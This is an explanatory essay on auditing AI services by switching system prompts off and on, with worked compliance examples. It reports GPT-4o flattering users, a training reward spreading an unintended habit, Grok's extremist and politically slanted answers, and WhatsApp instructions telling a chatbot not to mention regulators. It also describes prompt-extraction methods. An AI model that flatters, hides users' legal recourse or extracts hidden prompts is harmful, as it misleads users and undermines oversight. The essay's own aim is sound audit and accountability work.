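# Switching a system prompt off and on as evidence that an AI service follows a required policy

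## System prompts, training and the question put to an auditor

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator of an AI service places before the user's messages and that applies throughout the conversation. It turns a general language model, a program that writes by predicting what text comes next, into a particular product such as a benefits adviser or a coding tool. Companies rarely disclose their system prompts, according to *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the prompts of 88 commercial AI products.

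A system prompt is written in plain language, so a provider can show it to anyone who asks how the service behaves. Suppose a law, contract or published commitment sets a behaviour policy, meaning a rule for how the service must answer or act. The provider says its service follows the policy and points to the instruction in the system prompt that requires it. An auditor with access to the service could remove that instruction, ask the same questions again and compare the answers. What would the comparison prove?

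If answers get worse when an instruction is removed from the system prompt, the instruction was improving them, at least on those questions and with that model. This doesn't establish whether the live service follows the policy. A service can follow a rule that its system prompt never mentions, and an instruction can improve the answers a good deal while many of them still break the rule.

In a hypothetical case, a public agency buys an assistant to answer questions from the public, under a contract that requires the assistant to say when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on US federal purchasing, similarly requires language models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memorandum lists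 this duty under "truth-seeking". Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point out in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that this term could also require a model to cite sources or refuse false premises. The agency's contract includes only the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, which a tester can check one answer at a time.

Someone might ask the assistant whether a training grant counts as income in a claim for housing support, when one official page counts it and an older page leaves it out. An answer that tells the person the guidance conflicts follows the rule, but a confident "no" breaks it, even if "no" is correct.

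### From the question to the answer

The model produces the answer using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the service runs. Developers first train a model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave in chosen ways. A model's tendency to follow a system prompt comes largely from post-training, so how well even a perfectly worded prompt works depends on training that somebody else did earlier.

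The operator's text is also usually one of several sets of instructions that a model receives. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls all these layers together the "prompt stack". The model's developer sets baseline rules, the operator adds instructions for its own product, and the user's messages and saved preferences rank lowest. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes a ranking of this kind called the Chain of Command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a hard rule binds both operators and users, whereas a default such as a tone of voice gives way when one of them asks for something else. (OpenAI has since regrouped the guidance under five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.) *Prompt Governance* adds that the parties to a stack often cannot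 see one another's instructions. The agency's vendor, for example, might have the operator's text but not know that the model's developer has placed a line about uncertainty above it.

Documents, tools and filters also affect the answer, as they do in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that the assistant had opened to signed-in users of the government's app. Its builders use Anthropic's Claude without training it further. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the pilot in October 2025, describes how the system handles a question. Pattern-matching code first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. The model then classifies each remaining question, and the system responds according to the category. For a question about government guidance,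 the system searches an index of about 100,000 web pages, cut into roughly 700,000 pieces, and passes the closest matches to the model, which drafts an answer from them. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user sees it only if it passes.

Checks like these, on the question or the draft, are filters, which engineers also call guardrails. Other services add tools, such as a calculator or a database query, and the results reach the model in much the same way as the retrieved pages.

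The system prompt of GOV.UK Chat tells the model to base its answers only on government guidance. The official record also describes a request that the model ignore its training data, which no model can do literally, because it learned English from that data. Where the guidance does not fully cover a question, the assistant gives a "partial" answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) defends partial answers that admit their limits as better than misleading ones. Such answers are close to what the agency's contract requires, but a reader of one could not tell whether the admission came from the prompt, the retrieved pages, the filter or the model's training.

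The agency's rule could likewise sit in any layer, or in several at once:

| Layer | The rule in the housing example | After the auditor deletes the operator's instruction | What there is to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Post-training rewarded answers that admit a conflict | Stays | Training data, reward rules, saved versions of the model |
| Model developer's instructions | A general line about expressing uncertainty | Stays | The developer's text, if the developer discloses it |
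| Operator's system prompt | "If official pages disagree, tell the user" | Goes | The text and its earlier versions |
| Retrieved documents | A notice on the newer page that older guidance differs | Stays | The page index and the search settings |
| Output filter | A second model blocks drafts that hide a conflict | Stays | The filter's rules and logs |

An auditor who deletes the operator's line and sees no change has learned that the line wasn't needed for those questions. The good answers may come entirely from a source listed in another row of the table. OpenAI similarly cautions that its own rulebook covers the model and "not the entire product".

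### What an operator can edit and what stays in the weights

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the next conversation can run on the new text. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, explained in Fortune (2025) that changing a prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly and without a full update. He was speaking of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced extremist posts soon after its instructions changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quoted xAI as blaming an update to "an upstream code path", while The Decoder reported xAI's explanation that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt. Both explanations could be true if code assembles the prompt each time the service runs, because a fault in that code could then send the model an instruction that nobody intended.

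A developer can't remove a habit learned in post-training by deleting a line, as with a system prompt, because the habit is stored in weights that the model also uses for everything else it does. The developer has to train the model further or deploy a different version. OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the model in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, and the update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The first remedy was a new system message, which went out overnight, according to an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025). The old message had told the model to adapt to the user's tone. OpenAI still began to withdraw the update itself on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* sets out further plans for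 both training techniques and system prompts.

A later episode separates the effects of the system prompt and of training more clearly. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which came with a system prompt calling for playful language. OpenAI tracked the creature words over the course of training, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the Nerdy prompt as without it. The usage figures alone would suggest that the prompt caused the habit, since Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblins.

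The habit of using creature words came from a reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule grades the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score meant to encourage nerdiness was generally higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied that score only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to conversations without that prompt.

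GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions, and then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone who runs the command can see the behavior it suppressed. OpenAI addressed the cause in training by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. Mentioning goblins is harmless and the figures are OpenAI's own, but a model could learn to sound certain about doubtful evidence in the same way.

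A system prompt is a text that people can study without access to the model. Lin and colleagues sorted 3,249 instructions into those that protect users and those that work against them. Nearly every product (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, and roughly 40% had at least one that worked against the user. These figures describe only the wording of the prompts. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that prompts are easier for auditors to read than weights or training data, but warn that a regulator who checks only the wording may end up with "the certification of intent rather than performance".

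For post-training, an auditor would want the training examples, the reward rules and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at successive stages. Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI could search its own training data and rewards for goblins, but a buyer seldom has comparable access. The Office of Management and Budget notes that vendors further from the original developer generally have less information to give, and it advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose weights. Agencies may still ask about system prompts, filters and any changes a reseller has made. Even full training records would not settle whether the service follows the policy. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and can teach a model the right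 answer for an unintended reason.

### Switching the instruction off

The agency's auditor will often have the system prompt but not the training records, so the obvious experiment is an ablation, which means removing one component of a system to see what changes. The service runs with its system prompt in place in the on condition, and with all or part of that prompt removed or replaced with other text in the off condition. Both conditions receive the same questions, and everything else should stay the same.

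An auditor cannot replace this experiment by reading the prompt, because nobody can yet tell from an instruction's wording how much it will affect a model's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers that make claims about system-level instructions and found that the claims conflict. Some papers report that these instructions keep behaviour consistent, while others report that models drop them in long conversations or obey a lower-ranking instruction instead.

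Two quantities come out of the comparison. The compliance rate is the share of test cases in which the answer satisfies the behaviour policy. The prompt effect is the difference between two such rates:

prompt effect = compliance rate in the on condition − compliance rate in the off condition

Suppose the auditor writes 200 questions on which the official guidance is incomplete or contradictory. With the system prompt in place, the assistant admits the problem in 170 answers, a compliance rate of 85%. Without it, the assistant does so in 130, or 65%. The prompt effect is 20 percentage points, but 30 answers still break the rule with the prompt switched on. If the contract requires 95% compliance, the assistant fails this test even though the prompt clearly has an effect.

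A rival product might score 97% with its prompt and 96% without it. It would pass, even though its prompt effect is only one point. An agency that measured compliance by the prompt effect would buy the wrong assistant.

Access and incentives depend on who runs the test. The provider is best placed to run it because it holds the prompt and can configure the service freely, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. A contractor working for the agency has less at stake but needs the provider's cooperation to test the service with the prompt off. Lin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the text alone, with independent auditors reviewing prompts confidentially before a product goes live. A regulator may have legal powers to demand material, and the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already calls for evaluators to receive the system prompt. An outside researcher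 typically has only the public product, cannot turn the prompt off, and must rely on prompts that companies publish or others extract.

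## What an on-off comparison can and cannot prove

A provider that cites its system prompt as proof of compliance claims that the instruction exists, that the live service uses it, that it changes the answers, and that the answers satisfy the policy. The agency is paying for answers that satisfy the policy, and this last claim can be true or false whether or not the first three are true.

Each claim would fail on a different observation. For the operator's line "If official pages disagree, tell the user", they are:

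| Claim | What it means for the housing assistant | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction exists | The operator's system prompt contains the line | The version of the prompt for the audit date lacks the line |
| It is in use | The live service sends the line to the model with users' questions | Records of live requests from which the line is missing |
| It changes behaviour | The assistant admits conflicts more or less often because of the line | Answers that comply equally often, question by question, with the line and without it |
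| The service complies | At least 95% of live answers to such questions admit the conflict | A rate clearly below 95% on questions typical of live use |

The on-off comparison tests the third claim. Only the on condition bears on the fourth, and only if it matches the live service. An auditor needs documents and logs to check the first two, although a positive result helps a little. If deleting the line changes the answers, the line must have been reaching the model during the test. Even if the answers don't change, the line may have reached the model without having any effect. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often forget guardrails in the system prompt or fail to resolve conflicts between the prompt and the user.

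Financial auditors have long asked two separate questions about a company's controls: whether a control would prevent errors if staff operated it as prescribed, and whether it actually operates that way. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, includes both questions in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of controls over financial reporting. The standard also ranks the evidence for how well a control works. Asking staff about the control is weakest and never enough alone, observing it and inspecting documents are better, and performing it again is best. Reading a system prompt is a form of inspection, and running the questions is closer to performing the control again.

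The parallel is imperfect because a rule in accounting software does the same thing each time it runs, and an instruction to a language model may not. But another point in the PCAOB standard also applies here, which is that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. For example, 30 bad answers out of 200 are strong evidence against a requirement that 95% of answers comply, while 200 good answers to easy questions would establish little about the live service.

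### Four services and one required rate

Suppose four vendors bid for the agency's contract, which requires a 95% compliance rate. This example uses invented rates and leaves out sampling error for now.

| Service | On condition | Off condition | Prompt effect | Reaches 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 61% | 35 points | Yes |
| B | 96% | 95% | 1 point | Yes |
| C | 70% | 35% | 35 points | No |
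| D | 40% | 40% | 0 points | No |

Services A and C have the same prompt effect, but only A reaches the required compliance rate. C's vendor could truthfully advertise that its prompt doubles compliance, even though three in ten answers would still break the rule.

Services A and B both score 96% with their prompts on. A would fail without its prompt, but B would still pass, perhaps because post-training had already taught the model the behaviour.

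The prompt has almost no effect on B or D, but for opposite reasons. B almost never breaks the rule even without the instruction. D breaks it in six answers out of ten, and the instruction brings no overall improvement.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports an approximate but more extreme counterpart to A, in which the small model phi-3.5-mini classified online comments. The system prompt required it to respond only with "True" or "False". Without that prompt, and without worked examples in the question, almost none of the answers had the required form, but with the prompt nearly all did. A format rule is easy to follow, though, because the model can obey it without knowing anything about the comment. An instruction to admit conflicting evidence is harder to follow because the model has to notice the conflict first.

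*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes something closer to C. It reports a search of Claude models for unintended behaviours learned from training data, first without and then with Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts made these behaviours much less frequent but did not eliminate them. The paper leaves open whether the detailed rules caused the reduction or the model was adapting to the presence of other text before the question. An auditor who removes an entire prompt faces the same uncertainty about which part of it mattered.

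Two services can also reach similar rates in different ways, as A and B do. *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety?* compared a DeepSeek model with a version that had received additional safety training. With a suitable system prompt, the original model refused toxic requests at a rate within 5% of the safety-trained version's. It also wrongly refused harmless requests two to ten times less often. A tester who measured only refusals of toxic requests would have found the two similar, although one relied on an editable prompt and the other on its weights.

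### The prompt effect as a causal effect

Subtracting one rate from another is simple arithmetic. Reading the result as the effect of the prompt requires some assumptions, which are easier to see one question at a time. For question i, let Y_i(on) equal 1 if the answer complies with the prompt in place and 0 if it doesn't, and define Y_i(off) the same way for the service without the prompt. The prompt's effect on that question is Y_i(on) − Y_i(off). It equals 1 if the prompt turns a bad answer into a good one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Over n questions, the average is:

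prompt effect = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(on) − Y_i(off)] = compliance rate on − compliance rate off

Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. In medicine, researchers can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so they compare groups of patients, but an auditor can ask both configurations the same question. Models generate words partly at random, so two runs of the same configuration may differ. Y_i is therefore better read as the probability of a compliant answer, which the auditor estimates by asking the question several times.

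The difference measures the prompt's effect only if three things hold:

- The model is the same in both conditions. If the vendor moves to a new version between the two runs, the result mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the update.
- The inputs are the same. These include the retrieved pages as well as the questions, since a notice that appears on a housing page overnight could improve the second set of answers.
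- Nothing else changes. Filters, tools and settings stay as they were, and each question starts a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The result also applies only to the specific prompt and model tested. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions over long conversations, with and without a system prompt that set out the task. Most models did worse without the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro declined the most, but Llama 4 improved by about 2% on one measure. A vendor that tests its prompt on one model and then deploys another can't assume the result still holds.

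A New York Times test of Grok came fairly close to meeting these conditions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to the model through xAI's API, each time applying a system prompt that xAI had used in 2025. They also questioned "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without those editorial instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers. Because Unprompted Grok is a separate product, the comparison with it depends more heavily on the assumption that nothing except the prompt differed.

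In the Times results, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third by July 11, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of the leftward movement was on social issues. A single average score for political slant would have hidden some of this change, because shifts in opposite directions would have partly cancelled out.

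Gains and losses can cancel in compliance rates in the same way. Service D's 40% on and 40% off could mean that its prompt changes nothing, or that it repairs the answers to 40% of the questions and spoils the answers to a different 40%. For example, an instruction about pages that disagree might help where two pages conflict but distract the model where a single page is incomplete. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives limits on how much help and harm are possible for a given pair of rates. Service C's prompt could be repairing up to 65% of the answers while spoiling 30%. Service A's prompt could be spoiling at most 4%.

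An auditor who sees the results for each question can look for such harm directly, so the agency has good reason to ask for them. The limits matter when a vendor supplies only two percentages.

To test compliance, an auditor has to record whether each changed answer got better or worse, as well as how many answers changed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) measures the importance of each part of a prompt by removing it and recording how often the model's answer changes. In one example, a puzzle asks how many hours two people need to place 360 pieces, and the correct answer is 1. When the experimenters removed the requirement to convert units, the model usually answered 60, the number of minutes. Counting changes suits that study because it asks whether models know what affects their own answers.

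### Necessary, sufficient, or both

"The prompt makes the service comply" could mean that the prompt is necessary for compliance or that it is sufficient, and Tian and Pearl define a probability for each. The probability of necessity is the chance that an answer that complied when the prompt was on would have failed with the prompt off. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an answer that failed when the prompt was off would have complied with the prompt on.

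If the prompt never turns a good answer into a bad one, both follow from the two compliance rates:

probability of necessity = (on − off) / on

probability of sufficiency = (on − off) / (1 − off)

| Service | Answers the prompt could be repairing | Answers it could be spoiling | Necessity, if it spoils none | Sufficiency, if it spoils none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (96% on, 61% off) | 35–39% | 0–4% | 36% | 90% |
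| B (96% on, 95% off) | 1–5% | 0–4% | 1% | 20% |
| C (70% on, 35% off) | 35–65% | 0–30% | 50% | 54% |
| D (40% on, 40% off) | 0–40% | 0–40% | 0% | 0% |

These figures distinguish A from C, which have the same prompt effect. A's prompt repairs 90% of the answers that would otherwise fail, and C's repairs 54%. But the prompt is more likely to have been necessary for a good answer from C than for one from A, because C gives fewer good answers without it. Courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury, which Tian and Pearl relate to the "more probable than not" standard. C's prompt exactly doubles the compliance rate and A's raises it by a factor of about 1.6, so such a test would rank C, the failing service, above A.

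The distinction between necessary and sufficient also affects how an auditor should run the experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of experiment that overwrite signals inside a neural network. Disrupting a part of a working network tests whether that part is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while restoring a part in a disrupted network tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. With a single system prompt and everything else fixed, removing and restoring the prompt produce the same two conditions. The two tests differ when the service has other safeguards, because the auditor can either remove a part from the complete service or add it to a service with the other safeguards removed.

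### Two safeguards that conceal each other

Imagine that the housing assistant has both the operator's line about conflicting pages and an output filter that corrects drafts hiding a conflict. The auditor tries all four combinations and gets these invented rates:

| Operator's line | Output filter | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 96% |
| Off | On | 95% |
| On | Off | 95% |
| Off | Off | 40% |

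Removing either the line or the filter alone lowers the score by one point, but removing both lowers it by 56. Each safeguard compensates when the other is removed, so an auditor who ran only the two single-removal tests might report that neither mattered much.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the pattern with an OR gate, a circuit that gives the right output when either of its two inputs is right. Disrupting one input has no effect while the other is intact. Disrupting both and then restoring one at a time shows each one's effect on its own. In the housing example, either safeguard alone raises compliance from 40% to 95%.

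An AND gate, which needs both inputs, has the opposite problem. For example, the operator's line might tell the assistant to report any warning on a retrieved page, which has no effect unless the pages carry warnings. Compliance collapses if either the line or the warnings are removed, and when both are missing, restoring only one doesn't help. An auditor who credited each with the whole effect would count it twice.

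Researchers have found the same problem inside language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer, a stage at which the model combines information from different words, led another layer to increase its own contribution. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the paper found that this backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Disabling a part, known as ablation, can therefore underestimate that part's importance and credit the wrong part, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues. It adds that a single ablation can't show whether a backup switches on or responds in proportion to the disturbance.

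These experiments concern layers of a network. An auditor of a deployed service can have evidence that the experimenters lacked, because an output filter can keep a log of its corrections. In the housing example, the filter would be correcting about one draft in a hundred with the operator's line in place and more than half without it. The auditor could see the redundancy from the log even if the final compliance rates hardly changed.

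Whether the auditor needs to test the safeguards separately depends on the contract. The PCAOB standard lets financial auditors skip testing redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. Testing the complete service is enough if the agency requires only a 95% compliance rate, but if it requires two independent safeguards, the auditor has to test each with the other switched off.

### What the rule demands

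The value of the off condition depends on the kind of duty. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes rules that command a means from rules that require someone to attain or avoid an end. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* gives installing a warning sign in a certain colour scheme as an example of a commanded means. A ban on intentionally encoding a bias needs separate treatment because a violation depends on why someone acted as well as on what they did.

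The agency's 95% requirement is a duty to achieve an outcome, so the on condition alone determines whether a service complies. Services A and B pass, and C and D fail. The off condition can't change those verdicts, but it may help vendors fix the failures. C's vendor has an instruction that fixes about half of the failures and could try to extend it. D's vendor should first find out whether its instruction has no effect or helps some answers and harms others.

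A contract might instead require the vendor to install a specified control, such as an instruction telling the model to disclose conflicts in official guidance. Documents and logs can show that the instruction is present and in use, and all four services would then satisfy the contract if it is read literally. Ablation adds evidence about whether the instruction has an effect. The instructions in A and C work, though C's doesn't work well enough to produce a compliant service. D's appears to have no effect, at least on average.

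Service B is harder to judge under such a contract. Its instruction may be useless, or it may be a sound backup for something else that already produces the behaviour, as in the filter example. To find out, the auditor would have to switch off the other safeguard, which is impossible if that safeguard is the model's training. An agency that wants a working control should therefore say in the contract whether a backup counts, because otherwise a vendor could fail the test for having a well-trained model.

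The executive order behind the US procurement memorandum, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), includes a duty not to encode a bias intentionally, as well as a demand for truthful answers. If an assistant's answers favour one party and the slant disappears when an auditor removes the system prompt, that suggests the prompt caused it. Removing the prompt's lines one by one, and in combination, could narrow the cause to particular sentences.

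xAI did this after Grok's extremist posts of July 2025. Its engineers ran "multiple ablations" to find the responsible instructions, according to the company statement in Engadget, and identified three passages. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Nobody reading that sentence would have predicted praise for Hitler, so the experiment revealed something that the text could not. But the ablations neither support nor undermine xAI's account of an accidental update, which the company said was live for 16 hours. They would have come out the same if an employee had restored the lines on purpose.

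Evidence of intent has to come from outside the on-off comparison. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation*, a 1977 zoning case, the US Supreme Court held that a racially unequal impact does not make an official action unconstitutional unless the challenger also shows discriminatory intent. Relevant evidence includes the impact, the historical background, the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. Different law governs AI contracts, but most of these kinds of evidence have a counterpart in a prompt's history: who edited it, after what complaint, with whose approval and with what explanation.

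The Times investigation had some evidence of this sort. In June 2025 a user complained about Grok's answer on political violence, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, accused the chatbot of parroting the media and promised a fix. By July 6 the system prompt told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and under that prompt its answer to a question on the subject blamed the left. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the slant. The comparison of prompts supports the causal claim, and the sequence of complaint, promise and edit is evidence that the choices were deliberate.

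Even when an edit to a system prompt is deliberate, it may be unclear whether the company intended it. In May 2025 an xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt without approval. The employee presumably meant to add it, but a buyer would still have to ask whether the company was responsible for the choice or only for failing to prevent it.

A slant that remains when the prompt is off doesn't clear the provider either. It may come from training, and someone could have put it there deliberately. Neumann and colleagues warn that a provider could write a prompt to please a regulator while shaping the model's behaviour through further training. The auditor would then find an innocuous prompt that has little effect, and a slant whether the prompt is on or off.

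### Why not test only the on condition?

Users only get the service with its system prompt on, so an auditor could reasonably spend the whole budget testing that version with more questions, harder questions and longer conversations. If the policy requires the service to achieve an outcome, compliance depends on how the service behaves with the prompt on. An agency that has the budget for only one good test should test that version.

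The agency would lose any way to tell A from B. Both comply in 96% of cases today, but A's compliance depends on an instruction that can be edited. If an employee deletes it, or a fault in the code leaves it out, A's compliance falls to 61% and B's to 95%.

System prompts can change within days. The Decoder reports that xAI gave Grok new instructions on July 11, 2025 and restored an earlier prompt on July 15. A test run on July 10 with the prompt switched on would have been out of date the next day, and might have become relevant again on July 15.

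Behaviour can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give seven leading models 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to hardline. They asked each model 70 questions, ten times under each persona and ten times without one. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on economic issues and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum. The low figure for the models is more informative, since a model that resisted the personas would have stood out. Testing any of the seven for neutrality under one prompt would have given a buyer little basis for predicting its answers under another.

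If the prompt has a large effect, the agency should therefore seek assurances about how the prompt is protected. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, separates evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the developer's processes. Developers could, for example, describe how they prevent accidental or unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no such protection, even though a change of this kind had made Grok misbehave a month earlier. For Service A, the agency would want to know who can edit the prompt, receive notice of every change and repeat the test after each one. For Service B, it should worry more about the vendor replacing the model, which could remove the good behaviour without any change to the prompt.

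## Obtaining the system prompt and showing that it is in use

An auditor can't switch off an instruction without knowing what it is, and the result is of little use to the agency unless the live service uses the same text. The housing assistant's vendor can supply the text. To confirm that the service sends it to the model, the auditor also needs the model's own account of its instructions, a comparison of its answers with those of a test copy, the server's logs, or an attestation, which is a technical proof that a stated text or program was the one run.

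### Text from the provider

Some providers publish their system prompts, as xAI does for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, and others may share them confidentially. Either way, the auditor gets the exact wording and the provider becomes accountable for it. The agency can ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the text is complete and was in use on a given date.

Even an honest vendor may hand over only part of what the model receives, because the model's developer may have added instructions the vendor has never seen. The service may also assemble the prompt separately for each user. Suppose the housing vendor's prompt is a template. Code fills in the date and the user's council area, and adds the line about conflicting pages only when the service classifies the question as one about official guidance. If the service misclassifies such a question, the model doesn't receive the line,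 even though the template contains it. An auditor should therefore ask for the assembled text of particular requests as well as the template.

Published prompts can also omit the version that matters most. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect changes in a chatbot's instructions and used the Grok 4 prompt that xAI had published. They could not use the altered prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" answers of May 2025, because xAI never released it. If an audit covers several months, the agency needs every version from that period, with the dates each went live.

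### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 a provider accidentally disclosed some of its instructions. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that his company, Redact, read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. Browsers did not display the blocks, but anyone could read them in the pages' source code.

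One block concerned people who want to delete an account but have lost their phone or number. It gave the waiting periods for automatic deletion and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." When a user mentioned lawyers or courts, another block barred any reference to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user had raised them. But WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that users can complain to a regulator. Most of the other blocks were harmless. According to KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026), some explained that refunds for a paid version go through the app store.

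There is good evidence that this text existed. The Internet Archive's copy of the account-deletion page from October 9 contains the block, and its copy from October 18 does not. That evidence doesn't depend on Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media content and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In WIRED's October 19 report on the findings, WhatsApp, which Meta owns, said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. Without that reply, nobody outside the company could have been sure which system the notes were meant for.

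Neither the text nor the reply shows how often the chatbot obeyed. The removal of the blocks also doesn't show that the chatbot stopped receiving them, because the bug WhatsApp described was that they appeared on public pages. A company spokesperson defended the aim, telling WIRED that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice".

Where these instructions are stored matters for an on-off comparison. If the chatbot received them with the help articles, an auditor who removed only the system prompt would have left them in place in both conditions. The auditor would then have measured no effect from instructions that might have been shaping every answer on the subject. A request for "the system prompt" should therefore cover any text that instructs the model, wherever the provider stores it.

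### Asking the model for its instructions

An outside researcher with access only to the public product can ask the model for its instructions, which is called prompt extraction. This can produce a long and plausible text, but it is hard to know whether the text is the real system prompt.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the questioning. Their program chose among 28 ways of asking, half of them single messages and half spread over a conversation, and learned which worked on each model. In January 2026 they applied it to 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. They lacked the true prompt text for most of the 41, so they measured whether a model's answers agreed with one another.

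To do this they used embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure of closeness is:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for their magnitudes. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Zheng and colleagues averaged the similarity between repeated answers to one kind of question and the similarity between answers to different kinds. They counted 0.7 or more as success. All 41 models reached that threshold, but only 90% would have passed at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

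A model can give the same invented answer every time, so consistent answers don't prove that the recovered text is the real system prompt. Post-training teaches many models a stable description of themselves as helpful, honest and harmless, and they may repeat it whether or not a system prompt contains it. About 68% of the recovered texts amounted to a basic identity and general guidelines of this kind, and only 2% reproduced actual prompt text.

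Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, called itself a DeepSeek model when asked in three different ways and an OpenAI model when asked in another. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to training on the outputs of other companies' models. If they are right, some of what the models reported came from training, and an auditor looking for a system prompt needs to rule that out.

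The obvious control is to put the same questions to a model with no system prompt. If its answers also contain consistent "instructions", a high agreement score can't show that a prompt exists. The paper reports no such control. In one experiment's "none" setting, the model still had a base prompt and lacked only an instruction to keep it confidential. The researchers had also built those base prompts from the models' self-descriptions in the first experiment, so a model could have matched its base prompt fairly well by giving its usual self-description. The missing control matters because API users normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had none.

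The method did better where a true text was available. Its version of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published, and its version of the instructions for a component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 0.94 against text taken from the software package. In conversations with known prompts, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. High agreement may therefore be a good sign of accuracy when the model has a prompt, but it doesn't establish that the model has one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that without a public text their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

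In *Just Ask*, similarity to the reference prompt averaged 0.703 across five production systems, ranging from 0.621 for the coding tool Cursor to 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI. It is hard to tell from such a figure whether the one line an auditor cares about is accurate. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reversed an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, so that the agent had to refuse each step. The reversed rule still scored 96.72 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 86.53. BERTScore compares texts word by word, unlike the measure in *Just Ask*, so the two papers' scores can't be compared directly. But "tell the user" and "don't tell the user" are close by many measures, so the auditor has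 to read the line itself.

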